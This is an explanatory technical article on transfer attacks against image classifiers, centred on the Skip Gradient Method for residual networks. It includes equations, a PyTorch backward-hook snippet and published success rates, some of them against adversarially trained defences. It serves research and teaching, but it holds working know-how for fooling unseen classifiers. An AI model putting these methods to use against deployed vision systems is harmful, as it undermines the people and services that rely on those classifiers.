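# Skip-connection gradients and variance-reduced gradients in transfer attacks on residual networks: how they work, where they succeed and what they cost

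## Transfer attacks, iterative gradient steps and residual networks

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier puts it in the wrong class. Many such pictures also fool classifiers that the attacker has never had access to, and an attack that relies on this is called a transfer attack.

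Most transfer attacks follow a gradient, which measures how fast a network's error grows as each pixel's value rises. Researchers have altered this gradient in several ways to make more examples transfer. One way gives more weight to the gradient that flows through the shortcuts of a residual network, where a group of layers adds its output to its input. Another averages or corrects gradients taken at several nearby points or from several networks. Both start from the same plain iterative attack.

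Small changes to an image can greatly alter a network's output because images have so many pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with a single weighted sum $w^\top x$. A change $\eta$ to the input adds $w^\top \eta$ to the sum. If no input value may move by more than $\epsilon$, the sum grows most when every value moves by exactly $\epsilon$, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. With $n$ values and weights of average magnitude $m$, the sum then grows by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so individually imperceptible shifts can add up to a large change in the sum. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

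### The attacker, the surrogate and the target

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target network's weights and can compute its gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights but may be able to estimate the gradient from the network's responses to queries. This takes many queries and may expose the attack.

Transfer attacks don't query the target model while crafting an adversarial example. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, describe a strict version of this setting in which the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the weights of the target and may not query it, but can train a surrogate model on the same or similar data. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to craft the adversarial example, then presents the finished example to the target. According to *Adversarial Attacks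 and Defences Competition* (2018), the share of examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the data and other factors.

In benchmark experiments, the surrogate and target are usually public networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They have therefore learned from the same pictures, an advantage that an outside attacker may not have.

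The transfer success rate is the percentage of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies. For $N$ examples $x_i^{adv}$ with true labels $y_i$, it is

$$100 \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{class given by the target to } x_i^{adv} \neq y_i\big].$$

Experimenters normally start from images that the models already classify correctly, since otherwise ordinary mistakes would count as successes.

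That formula describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds when the target model predicts any wrong class, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only when the model predicts a wrong class the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that untargeted examples transferred readily between large models, but targeted examples rarely transferred with their chosen labels until the attack used several surrogates at once.

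### From one gradient step to many

Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its true class and $J(x, y)$ the loss, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to the true class. The attacker looks for an image $x^*$ with the highest loss, subject to $\|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means that no pixel value may differ from the original by more than the perturbation bound $\epsilon$. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, $\epsilon$ is commonly 15 or 16. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, stopped at 16 because people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if they perceive them at all.

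The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, spends the whole allowance in one step:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

Kurakin and colleagues turned this into an iterative attack, which they called the basic iterative method and which most later papers call I-FGSM. It takes small steps of size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient afresh at each new point:

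$$x^*_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y))\big\}, \qquad x^*_0 = x.$$

The clipping pulls each pixel back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and keeps it between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of $\alpha = 1$, which at $\epsilon = 16$ meant 20 iterations. Many later papers fix the number of steps $T$ and set $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, so no pixel can move more than $\epsilon$ from its original value.

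Suppose two pixels have values 100 and 150, with $\epsilon = 16$ and $T = 10$, so that $\alpha = 1.6$. If the surrogate's gradient at this point is $(0.8, -0.2)$, raising the first pixel or lowering the second increases the loss. The sign of the gradient is $(+1, -1)$, so one I-FGSM step gives $(101.6, 148.4)$. The loss is four times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second, but both move by the same amount because the sign discards the gradient's size. If the signs never changed, ten steps would end at $(116, 134)$, which FGSM reaches in one step, so I-FGSM differs from FGSM only when the gradient changes sign along the way.

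Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\Pi$ projects the result back into the allowed set, and they started it from random points inside that set. PGD also allows steps larger than $\epsilon/T$. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, for example, ran ten steps of size 2 under a bound of 16, so a pixel that kept moving the same way would reach the bound after eight steps and stay there.

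MI-FGSM adds momentum. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running total $g$ of past gradients and step along its sign:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^*_{t+1} = x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

Here $g_0 = 0$ and $\alpha = \epsilon/T$. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its entries' absolute values puts the gradients of different steps on one scale. With decay factor $\mu = 0$, the method reduces to I-FGSM. With $\mu = 1$, which gave the best transfer in their tests, it adds up all the scaled gradients so far.

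If the gradient at the second point is instead $(0.9, 0.1)$ for the same two pixels, I-FGSM raises the second pixel back to 150. MI-FGSM adds the two gradients to get $(1.7, -0.1)$, so it lowers that pixel again, to 146.8, because the second gradient's $0.1$ is too small to cancel the first gradient's $-0.2$.

The running time of all these attacks comes mainly from gradient evaluations. A gradient evaluation is one forward pass and one backward pass through one model for one image. FGSM needs one, and ten steps of I-FGSM, PGD or MI-FGSM need ten. The momentum in MI-FGSM adds no evaluations because it reuses gradients already computed. An attack that averages the gradient over $m$ noisy copies of the image needs $m$ evaluations at every step. These counts are comparable only between attacks on the same surrogate, because one evaluation on a 152-layer network takes far more arithmetic than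 one on an 18-layer network.

### Why success on the surrogate does not carry over

More computation does not reliably improve transfer. Dong and colleagues attacked ResNet-152, a 152-layer residual network, using 1,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation bound of 16, then tested the resulting adversarial images on three Inception networks.

| Attack on ResNet-152 | Gradient evaluations | ResNet-152 itself | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 |
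|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 72.9% | 35.0% | 28.2% | 27.5% |
| I-FGSM | 10 | 98.6% | 26.7% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 98.5% | 53.6% | 48.9% | 44.7% |

I-FGSM fooled its own surrogate almost every time but did worse than the single-step attack on every other model tested. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of steps from one to ten on another surrogate, Inception v3, I-FGSM's transfer success gradually fell.

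The proposed explanation is overfitting. An adversarial example that fits one surrogate too closely does badly on new models, just as a network that fits its training data too closely does badly on new data. Different classifiers learn similar boundaries between classes, but each also has small irregular regions of error that the others lack. FGSM takes one large step on the assumption that the loss is linear, and often fails. I-FGSM follows the surrogate's loss more closely and can end up in one of the error regions specific to that surrogate.

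The results of Mądry and colleagues are consistent with this, although they were studying a different question. For each of several images from two small datasets, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had almost equal loss. If large networks behave the same way, an attacker can find many solutions that are equally good on the surrogate, but can't tell from the surrogate's loss which of them also work on other models.

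Wu, Zhu and colleagues found that multi-step attacks transferred better than single-step ones for most of the model pairs they tested, whereas Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had reported that multi-step attacks transfer somewhat less well. With five steps under a bound of 15, the iterative attack from DenseNet-121 fooled the larger DenseNet-161 73.6% of the time, against 38.5% for FGSM. FGSM did better from VGG-13, an older design without shortcuts, to ResNet-18, with a success rate of 35.5% against 26.8% for the iterative attack.

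Wu, Wang and colleagues report similar results. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, replacing one FGSM step with ten PGD steps raised the success rate on DenseNet-201 from 37.5% to 51.5%, but changed it by no more than about one percentage point on the Inception networks. So the harm from overfitting depends on how closely the target resembles the surrogate. *Looking From the Future* (2024) describes the transfer of I-FGSM as very poor, which is true only when the target and surrogate are dissimilar.

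In the table, adding momentum to I-FGSM roughly doubled its transfer without extra gradient evaluations. Dong and colleagues measured that successive updates pointed in more similar directions than those of I-FGSM, and they argue that this steadiness helps the image move past regions specific to the surrogate. They also suggest that transfer may improve simply because the total perturbation is larger, since steady updates leave more pixels far from their original values under the same per-pixel bound.

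### Additions that recur in the experiments

Comparisons of transfer attacks combine these basic methods with a handful of others:

- Nesterov momentum (NI-FGSM) computes the gradient at a point a little ahead, where the accumulated momentum is about to carry the image, which *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) credits with helping the attack leave poor local optima.
- Diverse input (DI) randomly resizes and pads the image, with a set probability, before each gradient evaluation.
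- Translation invariance (TI), from *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), smooths the gradient with a fixed kernel, as a cheap substitute for averaging the gradients of many shifted copies of the image.
- Scale invariance (SI) averages the gradients of several copies of the image whose pixel values the attacker has scaled down by different factors.
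- A logit-averaged ensemble attacks several surrogates at once by averaging their logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities.

DI and TI leave the number of gradient evaluations unchanged. SI multiplies it by the number of copies, and an ensemble of $K$ surrogates multiplies it by $K$. The ensemble's extra computation is worthwhile on ordinary targets. When Dong and colleagues ran MI-FGSM on three surrogates together and held out Inception v3, they fooled it 87.9% of the time. Averaging the predicted probabilities instead gave 83.3%, and averaging the losses gave 81.9%.

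### Normally trained and adversarially trained targets

All the targets so far were trained normally, on unaltered photographs. Adversarial training mixes adversarial examples into the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. To save compute, some versions make these examples with a single gradient step. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that this can teach the network to distort its own gradient near each image, which weakens the attack used in training but leaves the network vulnerable to examples made on other networks. To address this, they took some of the training examples from other, fixed networks.

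Three of the resulting models became the standard hard targets in this literature: two versions of Inception v3, with the suffixes ens3 and ens4, and one of Inception-ResNet v2. Each is a single network, and the number in the suffix is how many models, including the network itself, supplied adversarial examples during its training. Wu, Wang and colleagues mistakenly describe the targets as ensembles of three or four networks.

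In tests by Dong and colleagues, I-FGSM examples made on ResNet-152 fooled these three models only 6% to 9% of the time, and MI-FGSM examples 13% to 22%. Even attacking an ensemble of six models with 20 momentum steps, which takes 120 gradient evaluations per image, fooled none of the three more than 40.3% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues report that iterative white-box attacks still defeat these adversarially trained models, so a high transfer rate against them shows that an attack can get past this one defence but is little evidence that it would work on networks that also withstand white-box attacks.

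### Residual networks and DenseNets

ResNet-152 and its smaller relatives consist of residual blocks. A block takes an input $z$ and returns

$$z + f(z).$$

The residual module $f$ is a short stack of layers. The skip connection carries $z$ past those layers unchanged, and the network then adds it to their output, $f(z)$. If $z = (2, 5)$ and $f(z) = (0.3, -1)$, the block returns $(2.3, 4)$. The module only has to learn a correction to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. VGG networks, Inception v3 and Inception v4 have no skip connections, but Inception-ResNet v2 combines them with Inception layers.

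A DenseNet also carries earlier results forward, but it concatenates them instead of adding them as a ResNet does. With the same numbers, a dense layer would pass on $(2, 5, 0.3, -1)$, keeping the old features intact and placing the new ones beside them. Every later layer in the same group receives all of these features. Wu, Wang and colleagues nevertheless treat DenseNets as members of the ResNet family and count about 30 times as many usable skip connections in DenseNet-201 as in ResNet-152. The formula $z + f(z)$ does not literally describe a DenseNet, which matters for any attack derived from it.

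A residual block outputs $z + f(z)$, where $z$ is its input and $f$ is the residual module. If $z$ is a single number, the derivative is $1 + f'(z)$. In the backward pass, the gradient at the block's output therefore reaches the input both unchanged through the skip connection and multiplied by $f'(z)$ through the residual module. I-FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM add these two parts without reweighting them, whereas the Skip Gradient Method shrinks the part that comes through the module.

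## How the Skip Gradient Method changes backpropagation

A residual network chains many blocks of the form $z + f(z)$. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels by working backwards from the loss through all of these blocks, multiplying by the derivative of one layer after another. The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) adds one extra factor to this multiplication.

Take three blocks in a row and treat every value as a single number:

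$$z_1 = z_0 + f_1(z_0), \qquad z_2 = z_1 + f_2(z_1), \qquad z_3 = z_2 + f_3(z_2).$$

Each block has the derivative $1 + f_i'$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_0} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_3}\,(1+f_3')(1+f_2')(1+f_1').$$

In an actual network, $z$ is a vector, so the 1 becomes the identity matrix and $f_i'$ a matrix of partial derivatives, but the product keeps the same form.

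### Paths through the blocks

Multiplying out the three brackets gives eight terms, each corresponding to one path from the loss back to the input. At every block, the path takes either the shortcut, which contributes a factor of 1, or the residual module, which contributes $f_i'$. A network with $L$ blocks has $2^L$ paths, so ResNet-152, with 50 blocks, has more than $10^{15}$. Multiplying block by block gives their sum without computing each path separately.

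Wu and colleagues, who introduced SGM in *Skip Connections Matter*, multiply the derivative of every residual module by a decay factor $\gamma$, which is greater than 0 and at most 1:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_L}\prod_{i=1}^{L}\big(1+\gamma f_i'\big)\,\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}.$$

The last factor covers any layers between the image and the first block, which have no shortcut and no decay. With $\gamma = 1$ the expression is the ordinary gradient. With a smaller $\gamma$, a path through $k$ residual modules has weight $\gamma^k$. For three blocks and $\gamma = 0.5$, paths through zero, one, two and three modules have weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

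| Residual modules on the path | Term in the ordinary gradient | Weight in SGM | Weight at $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $1$ | $1$ | 1 |
| first | $f_1'$ | $\gamma$ | 0.5 |
| second | $f_2'$ | $\gamma$ | 0.5 |
| third | $f_3'$ | $\gamma$ | 0.5 |
| first and second | $f_1' f_2'$ | $\gamma^2$ | 0.25 |
| first and third | $f_1' f_3'$ | $\gamma^2$ | 0.25 |
| second and third | $f_2' f_3'$ | $\gamma^2$ | 0.25 |
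| all three | $f_1' f_2' f_3'$ | $\gamma^3$ | 0.125 |

The decay favours short paths, but longer ones still contribute. Suppose, artificially, that every module in ResNet-152 had a derivative of 1. In the ordinary gradient, the average path would then cross 25 of the 50 modules. Weighting the paths with $\gamma = 0.2$ would lower that average to about 8.

Only the relative weights of the paths matter, because the attack uses the sign of the gradient. VGG19 has no shortcuts, so every path crosses every layer, and multiplying by $\gamma$ at each layer would scale the whole gradient by the same positive number and leave every sign unchanged.

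The attacker uses the altered gradient wherever an attack would use the ordinary one. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, "SGM" on its own means PGD, or FGSM for single-step attacks, with the altered gradient. The attacker can also add momentum and diverse inputs.

### When the decay reverses a step

Let the derivatives of the three modules be $-3$, $0.5$ and $0.5$, and let the loss rise by one unit for each unit of $z_3$. The ordinary gradient is

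$$(1-3)(1+0.5)(1+0.5) = -4.5.$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$ it becomes

$$(1-0.6)(1+0.1)(1+0.1) = 0.484.$$

An attacker would lower the input when following the ordinary gradient but raise it when using SGM. The direction reverses because the first bracket changes sign when the module's derivative lies between $-1/\gamma$ and $-1$. That range is $-5$ to $-1$ for $\gamma = 0.2$ but only $-2$ to $-1$ for $\gamma = 0.5$, so the example's gradient keeps its sign at $\gamma = 0.5$, with a value of $-0.78$.

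With more than one pixel, reversals don't need such large derivatives. Suppose a block sends back $(0.4, 0.3)$ through its shortcut and $(0.2, -0.5)$ through its module. Their sum is $(0.6, -0.2)$, so I-FGSM raises the first pixel and lowers the second. Halving the module's part changes the sum to $(0.5, 0.05)$, so the attack raises both. The second pixel changes direction because the module's part opposed the shortcut's part there and slightly outweighed it.

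### A direction that is not the gradient of the surrogate's loss

SGM changes only the backward pass. The surrogate still computes the same scores and loss, but the backward pass generally no longer returns the gradient of that loss.

SGM takes its derivatives at the values the original network computed, so its result also differs from the gradient of a network with weaker modules. Replacing every block with $z + \gamma f(z)$ would change the inputs to later blocks and the loss itself.

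With two or more pixels, there may be no function at all that has SGM's direction as its gradient. Take a single block with $f(z) = (z_2, 0)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ now stand for two pixels, and let the loss be half the square of the block's first output, $\tfrac{1}{2}(z_1+z_2)^2$. The true gradient is $(z_1+z_2,\ z_1+z_2)$. SGM gives

$$\big(z_1+z_2,\ \gamma(z_1+z_2)\big).$$

In general, no smooth function has this as its gradient. If one did, the first entry would change with $z_2$ at the same rate as the second changes with $z_1$, but those rates are 1 and $\gamma$, which are equal only when there is no decay. *Transferable Adversarial Attack Based on Integrated Gradients* (2022) places SGM among the attacks that modify the gradient calculation to estimate the gradients of a smoother surface, which may still be useful as a loose description.

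An SGM step may therefore lower the surrogate's loss, as it would in the scalar example, whereas a small enough step along the sign of a nonzero true gradient always raises it. That guarantee may not hold for the larger steps used in attacks with a bound of 16, and Wu and colleagues found that SGM's direction often works better even on the surrogate itself. With one step under that bound, SGM raised the success rate on ResNet-152 from 71.5% to 76.9% and on DenseNet-201 from 81.5% to 87.7%.

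In tests on eight surrogates with bounds from 1 to 64, SGM beat FGSM except when the bound was below 2, where the true gradient is reliable across the whole allowed region. With ten steps on ResNet-152, both directions had a 99.9% success rate on the surrogate, so any reversed steps did not prevent the attack from succeeding there.

### Whether lower layers receive more decay

Wu and colleagues write that the reduction accumulates during backpropagation, so the residual gradients of lower layers, which are nearer the image, shrink more times than those of higher layers. They consider this appropriate because the shortcuts already preserve low-level features well.

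Their own formula treats all depths alike, because each $f_i'$ appears in it once, with one factor of $\gamma$. In the table, the four paths that cross the first module have weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125, and so do the four that cross the third. The same symmetry holds for any number of blocks.

Decay does accumulate in the gradient at intermediate points. The third module receives a gradient with no decay, while the gradient reaching the first module already contains a term with $\gamma^2$, from the path through the third and second modules. But whatever passes through the third module still has to cross the second and first blocks, where some of it shrinks again, so this difference between the modules is gone by the time the gradient reaches the image. To suppress the lower modules more strongly, an attacker would need a smaller $\gamma$ for those blocks.

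An extended version of the paper, *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024), repeats the derivation without this claim.

### The ResNet-18 experiment

Wu and colleagues motivated the method with a small experiment on ResNet-18, which has eight residual blocks. They used I-FGSM to make adversarial examples from 5,000 ImageNet validation images, with a perturbation bound of 16, and tested them on VGG19. At the last three blocks, they chose whether the gradient flowed back through the shortcut or through the residual module.

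Skipping the last two residual modules during backpropagation raised the success rate on VGG19 from 52.52% to 62.10%. The gradient path through all three modules had the lowest success rate. VGG19 has no skip connections, so the gain can't come from a shared reliance on shortcuts.

In the notation above, removing a module from the backward pass means setting its $\gamma$ to 0. The experiment did this in a few late blocks, whereas SGM applies a partial decay in every block. The results suggested that the ordinary gradient gives some modules too much weight for transfer, but they could not show how much weight those modules should have or whether the early blocks need the same treatment. The experiment used only one surrogate and one target.

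Wang and colleagues note that, in the same experiment, attack success falls if the whole gradient comes through the shortcuts. They attribute this to how little information about the input then remains.

### Applying the decay with backward hooks

The change needs no new network or retraining. It can be made with a backward hook in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. The *torch.Tensor.register_hook* documentation describes this hook as a function that PyTorch calls whenever it computes the gradient with respect to a chosen tensor (an array of numbers). The hook may return a new gradient, which PyTorch then uses instead.

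The right place for the hook is the output of the residual module, just before the network adds it to the shortcut. In a block written by hand, the decay takes one extra line:

```
out = f(z)
out.register_hook(lambda grad: gamma * grad)
return z + out
```

The hook on `out` multiplies the gradient arriving there by $\gamma$, so the gradient that the module's layers pass back to $z$ shrinks by the same factor. The shortcut's gradient does not pass through `out`, so it is unchanged. A hook on $z$ would not work because the gradient there is already the sum of both parts, and the hook would shrink them equally.

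The hooks add one multiplication per block and no further gradient evaluations. The attacker can remove them afterwards to get the ordinary gradient back.

Hooks can also be placed inside the module on its ReLUs, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Wang and colleagues do this for P-DARTS, a network designed by automated search, multiplying the gradient by $\gamma$ at every ReLU during backpropagation. On a residual module with two ReLUs, this would scale the gradient by $\gamma^2$ instead of the $\gamma$ in the formula. To match the formula with $\gamma = 0.2$, each hook would have to multiply by $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45. The original ResNet design has another ReLU after the addition. Decaying the gradient there does no harm, because every path passes through that ReLU and the sign step discards the common factor.

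### Blocks that do not fit the formula

A few blocks in every ResNet change the size or number of the feature maps, the grids of values that one layer passes to the next. The input and output of these blocks have different shapes and can't be added directly, so the shortcut first resizes the input with a small convolution. If $W$ is the derivative of that convolution, the block contributes $W + f'$ to the product instead of $1 + f'$.

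The published formula applies only when the shortcut is unchanged, so it does not cover blocks with a resizing convolution. The natural extension is $W + \gamma f'$, which treats that convolution as part of the shortcut. Applying $\gamma$ to both parts would instead give $\gamma(W + f')$. The common factor would again drop out, and SGM would have no effect in that block.

DenseNets depart further from the formula, because they concatenate features instead of adding them. Let $h(z)$ be the new features that a dense layer computes from its input $z$, $a$ the gradient that later layers send back to the old features and $b$ the gradient that they send back to the new ones. For single numbers, the ordinary gradient at $z$ is

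$$a + h'(z)\,b,$$

and the equivalent of SGM is $a + \gamma h'(z)\,b$. A path through $k$ dense layers again has weight $\gamma^k$. Wu and colleagues describe the rule for DenseNets only in general terms, as a multiplication by $\gamma$ whenever the gradient passes a residual module, and they derive it only for blocks that add. Between groups of dense layers a DenseNet has transition layers without a way around them, where a decay would make no difference to the signs.

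Wang and colleagues extend the rule to other kinds of networks, including vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and passes them through a series of blocks. Each block contains an attention module, which mixes information between patches, and a small network that processes each patch separately. Each of these two modules has a shortcut around it. A path through both modules has weight $\gamma^2$, a path through only one has weight $\gamma$, and the path around both has weight 1. In tests with a separate decay factor for each module, transfer was highly sensitive to the attention module's factor.

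Inception v3 has no shortcuts, but its blocks contain parallel branches of different lengths. In Wang and colleagues' example block, two branches have one convolution each (one of them after a pooling step), and the others have two and three. Multiplying by $\gamma$ at every convolution gives the branches weights of $\gamma$, $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and $\gamma^3$. They also tried applying the decay only once per path, and found that decaying at every layer was critical for stronger transfer. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since a single $\gamma$ on all four branches of such a block would be a common factor and could not change the sign of any gradient component.

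### Choosing gamma without the target

For the multi-step attack, Wu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.2 on ResNet surrogates and 0.5 on DenseNets. For the single-step attack, they used weaker decay, 0.5 on ResNets and 0.7 on DenseNets.

An attacker who can't query the target can't tune $\gamma$ on it. Tuning on the surrogate doesn't help, because a multi-step attack fools the surrogate almost every time at any $\gamma$. The attacker can instead tune $\gamma$ on a second model of their own that stands in for the target. This works if the best $\gamma$ depends mainly on the surrogate. Wu and colleagues tested whether it does by varying $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 1 and measuring the success of a ten-step attack on VGG19, Inception v3 and a 154-layer network called SENet-154.

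For a given surrogate, the curves for the three targets had similar shapes. An attacker with DenseNet-201 as the surrogate could tune $\gamma$ on VGG19 and get 0.5, which was also the best value against SENet-154. Wu and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ in the same way for attacks crafted on several surrogates at once, using DenseNet-201 as the target for ResNet-34 and ResNet-152, and ResNet-152 as the target for DenseNet-201.

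All three targets in that sweep were ordinary ImageNet classifiers that also appear among the targets in the paper's main results. This overlap probably did little to raise the reported success rates, because the three targets had similar best values of $\gamma$, and tuning on a different target should have led to nearly the same value.

Lowering $\gamma$ improves transfer only up to a point. On DenseNets, transfer improved as $\gamma$ fell to about 0.5 and then got worse. On ResNets, it kept improving down to about 0.2. Wu and colleagues explain the decline by arguing that the shortcuts favour low-level information, which transfers better, but that an attack also needs some high-level information about the class.

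At $\gamma = 0.5$, a path through three residual modules keeps an eighth of its weight, and at $\gamma = 0.1$ it keeps a thousandth. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, only the path that avoids every module remains, so the altered gradient no longer uses any residual module's derivative.

Wang and colleagues likewise found that the best decay factor for ResNet-50 was near 0.2, but for Inception v3 it was about 0.6. They suggest that stronger decay may make the gradient vanish in a network without shortcuts. As a compromise, they used 0.6 for every surrogate in most of their experiments, so their ResNet-50 results come from weaker decay than was best for that network.

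## Where the Skip Gradient Method raises transfer and where it does not

Wu and colleagues ran SGM on eight surrogates: ResNet-18, 34, 50, 101 and 152, and DenseNet-121, 169 and 201. They attacked ten targets. Seven were normally trained (VGG19, ResNet-152, DenseNet-201, SENet-154, Inception v3, Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet v2), and the other three were the standard adversarially trained Inception networks.

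Each attack generated untargeted adversarial examples from 5,000 ImageNet validation images with a perturbation bound of 16, and the experiment was repeated five times with different random seeds. Iterative attacks took 10 steps against the normally trained targets and 20 against the adversarially trained ones. The standard deviation between runs was usually below one percentage point.

Wu and colleagues chose images that all the surrogates classified correctly, but did not require the targets to classify them correctly too. If VGG19 or an Inception network misclassified the original image, that mistake could count as a successful attack. This probably raises every reported success rate a little, but should affect the differences between attacks much less.

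### Gains over PGD

The first comparison used Inception v3 as the target and $\gamma = 0.5$ for every surrogate.

| Surrogate | PGD | SGM, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.23% | 28.92% | 5.69 |
| ResNet-34 | 24.38% | 43.43% | 19.05 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.80% | 36.71% | 13.91 |
| ResNet-101 | 22.98% | 38.38% | 15.40 |
| ResNet-152 | 26.56% | 44.84% | 18.28 |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.71% | 57.38% | 26.67 |
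| DenseNet-169 | 30.90% | 60.45% | 29.55 |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.01% | 65.48% | 29.47 |

ResNet-18 gained the least by a wide margin. When Wu and colleagues compared SGM with other transfer attacks, SGM beat them on almost every surrogate, and ResNet-18 was the main exception. ResNet-34 gained slightly more than ResNet-152, so depth alone does not determine the gain.

SGM can do better on ResNets than the table shows, because ResNets need stronger decay than DenseNets. In the main experiments, with $\gamma = 0.2$, SGM on ResNet-152 fooled Inception v3 57.22% of the time instead of 44.84%. The DenseNet-201 figure stayed at 65.48% because the main experiments kept $\gamma = 0.5$ for that network.

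### Compared with other ten-step attacks

PGD is a weak baseline for transfer. Wu and colleagues also ran momentum (MI), random resizing and padding (DI), and translation smoothing (TI), all of which need the same ten gradient evaluations as SGM. These are the results with ResNet-152 as the surrogate:

| Attack | VGG19 | DenseNet-201 | SENet-154 | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 |
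|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45.03% | 51.49% | 29.35% | 26.56% | 21.03% | 19.10% |
| TI | 54.59% | 63.77% | 41.89% | 37.97% | 36.25% | 28.90% |
| MI | 65.42% | 75.79% | 53.07% | 50.22% | 43.32% | 41.71% |
| DI | 74.01% | 77.81% | 57.49% | 53.95% | 47.16% | 43.47% |
| SGM | 79.90% | 81.56% | 61.83% | 57.22% | 48.57% | 45.44% |

SGM did best on all six targets. It beat PGD by 26 to 35 points but DI by only 1.4 to 5.9. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, its lead over the best of the other attacks was larger, between 2.6 and 8.5 points. Wu and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ for the surrogates but ran the older attacks with their published settings, so tuning may explain some of the smallest leads.

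In Wu and colleagues' experiments, SGM transferred better than momentum (MI) while changing the image less, so larger perturbations do not explain its advantage. The root mean square change per pixel was 6.29 for PGD, 7.71 for SGM and 12.55 for MI.

### Single-step attacks

SGM's gains are much smaller when the attack takes only one step. With ResNet-152 as the source model, SGM's improvement over FGSM ranged from 1.2 percentage points on SENet-154 to 6.2 on DenseNet-201. Translation smoothing did better than SGM on three targets: VGG19 (49.61% against 47.54%), Inception v3 (33.59% against 29.41%) and Inception v4 (29.05% against 25.11%).

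Wu and colleagues suggest that smoothing helps single-step attacks transfer between different architectures. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, however, SGM beat smoothing on all the targets, including those three. Its best single-step success rate on an unseen target with this surrogate was still only 56.97%, on VGG19, whereas the ten-step version reached 82.66%.

### Adding SGM to momentum and random resizing

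Wu and colleagues also combined SGM with MI and DI on DenseNet-201.

| Attack on DenseNet-201 | Inception v3, without SGM | Inception v3, with SGM | Inception v4, without SGM | Inception v4, with SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 59.62% | 81.50% | 54.85% | 70.42% |
| DI | 60.04% | 77.70% | 56.15% | 71.93% |
| MI and DI | 76.68% | 85.72% | 75.20% | 81.23% |

Across the six unseen targets, SGM added 12 to 22 points to MI or DI alone but only 6 to 10 points to the two together. On Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet v2, MI and DI together did better than SGM combined with just one of them. SGM's benefit therefore partly overlaps with that of the older methods, but combining all three gave the highest success rate on every unseen target, from 80.50% to 93.92%.

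### Adversarially trained targets

SGM alone did worse than translation smoothing against the adversarially trained networks. The next table covers two of these targets and includes an attack on ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 together.

| Surrogate | Adversarially trained target | PGD | SGM | TI | TI with SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Inception v3 (ens3) | 12.47% | 31.57% | 45.36% | 52.62% |
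| ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2 | 6.97% | 20.02% | 38.19% | 43.96% |
| DenseNet-201 | Inception v3 (ens3) | 18.16% | 41.45% | 42.76% | 46.11% |
| DenseNet-201 | Inception-ResNet v2 | 10.40% | 29.41% | 34.28% | 39.32% |
| All three | Inception v3 (ens3) | 37.63% | 66.08% | 75.04% | 87.65% |
| All three | Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.49% | 51.16% | 66.24% | 77.75% |

Wu and colleagues write that ResNet-152 was a better surrogate than DenseNet-201 against these targets, the reverse of what they found with normally trained ones. Their results support this only for attacks that include translation smoothing, which helped much more on ResNet-152 and so accounts for the reversal. Without smoothing, PGD, MI, DI and SGM all transferred better from DenseNet-201.

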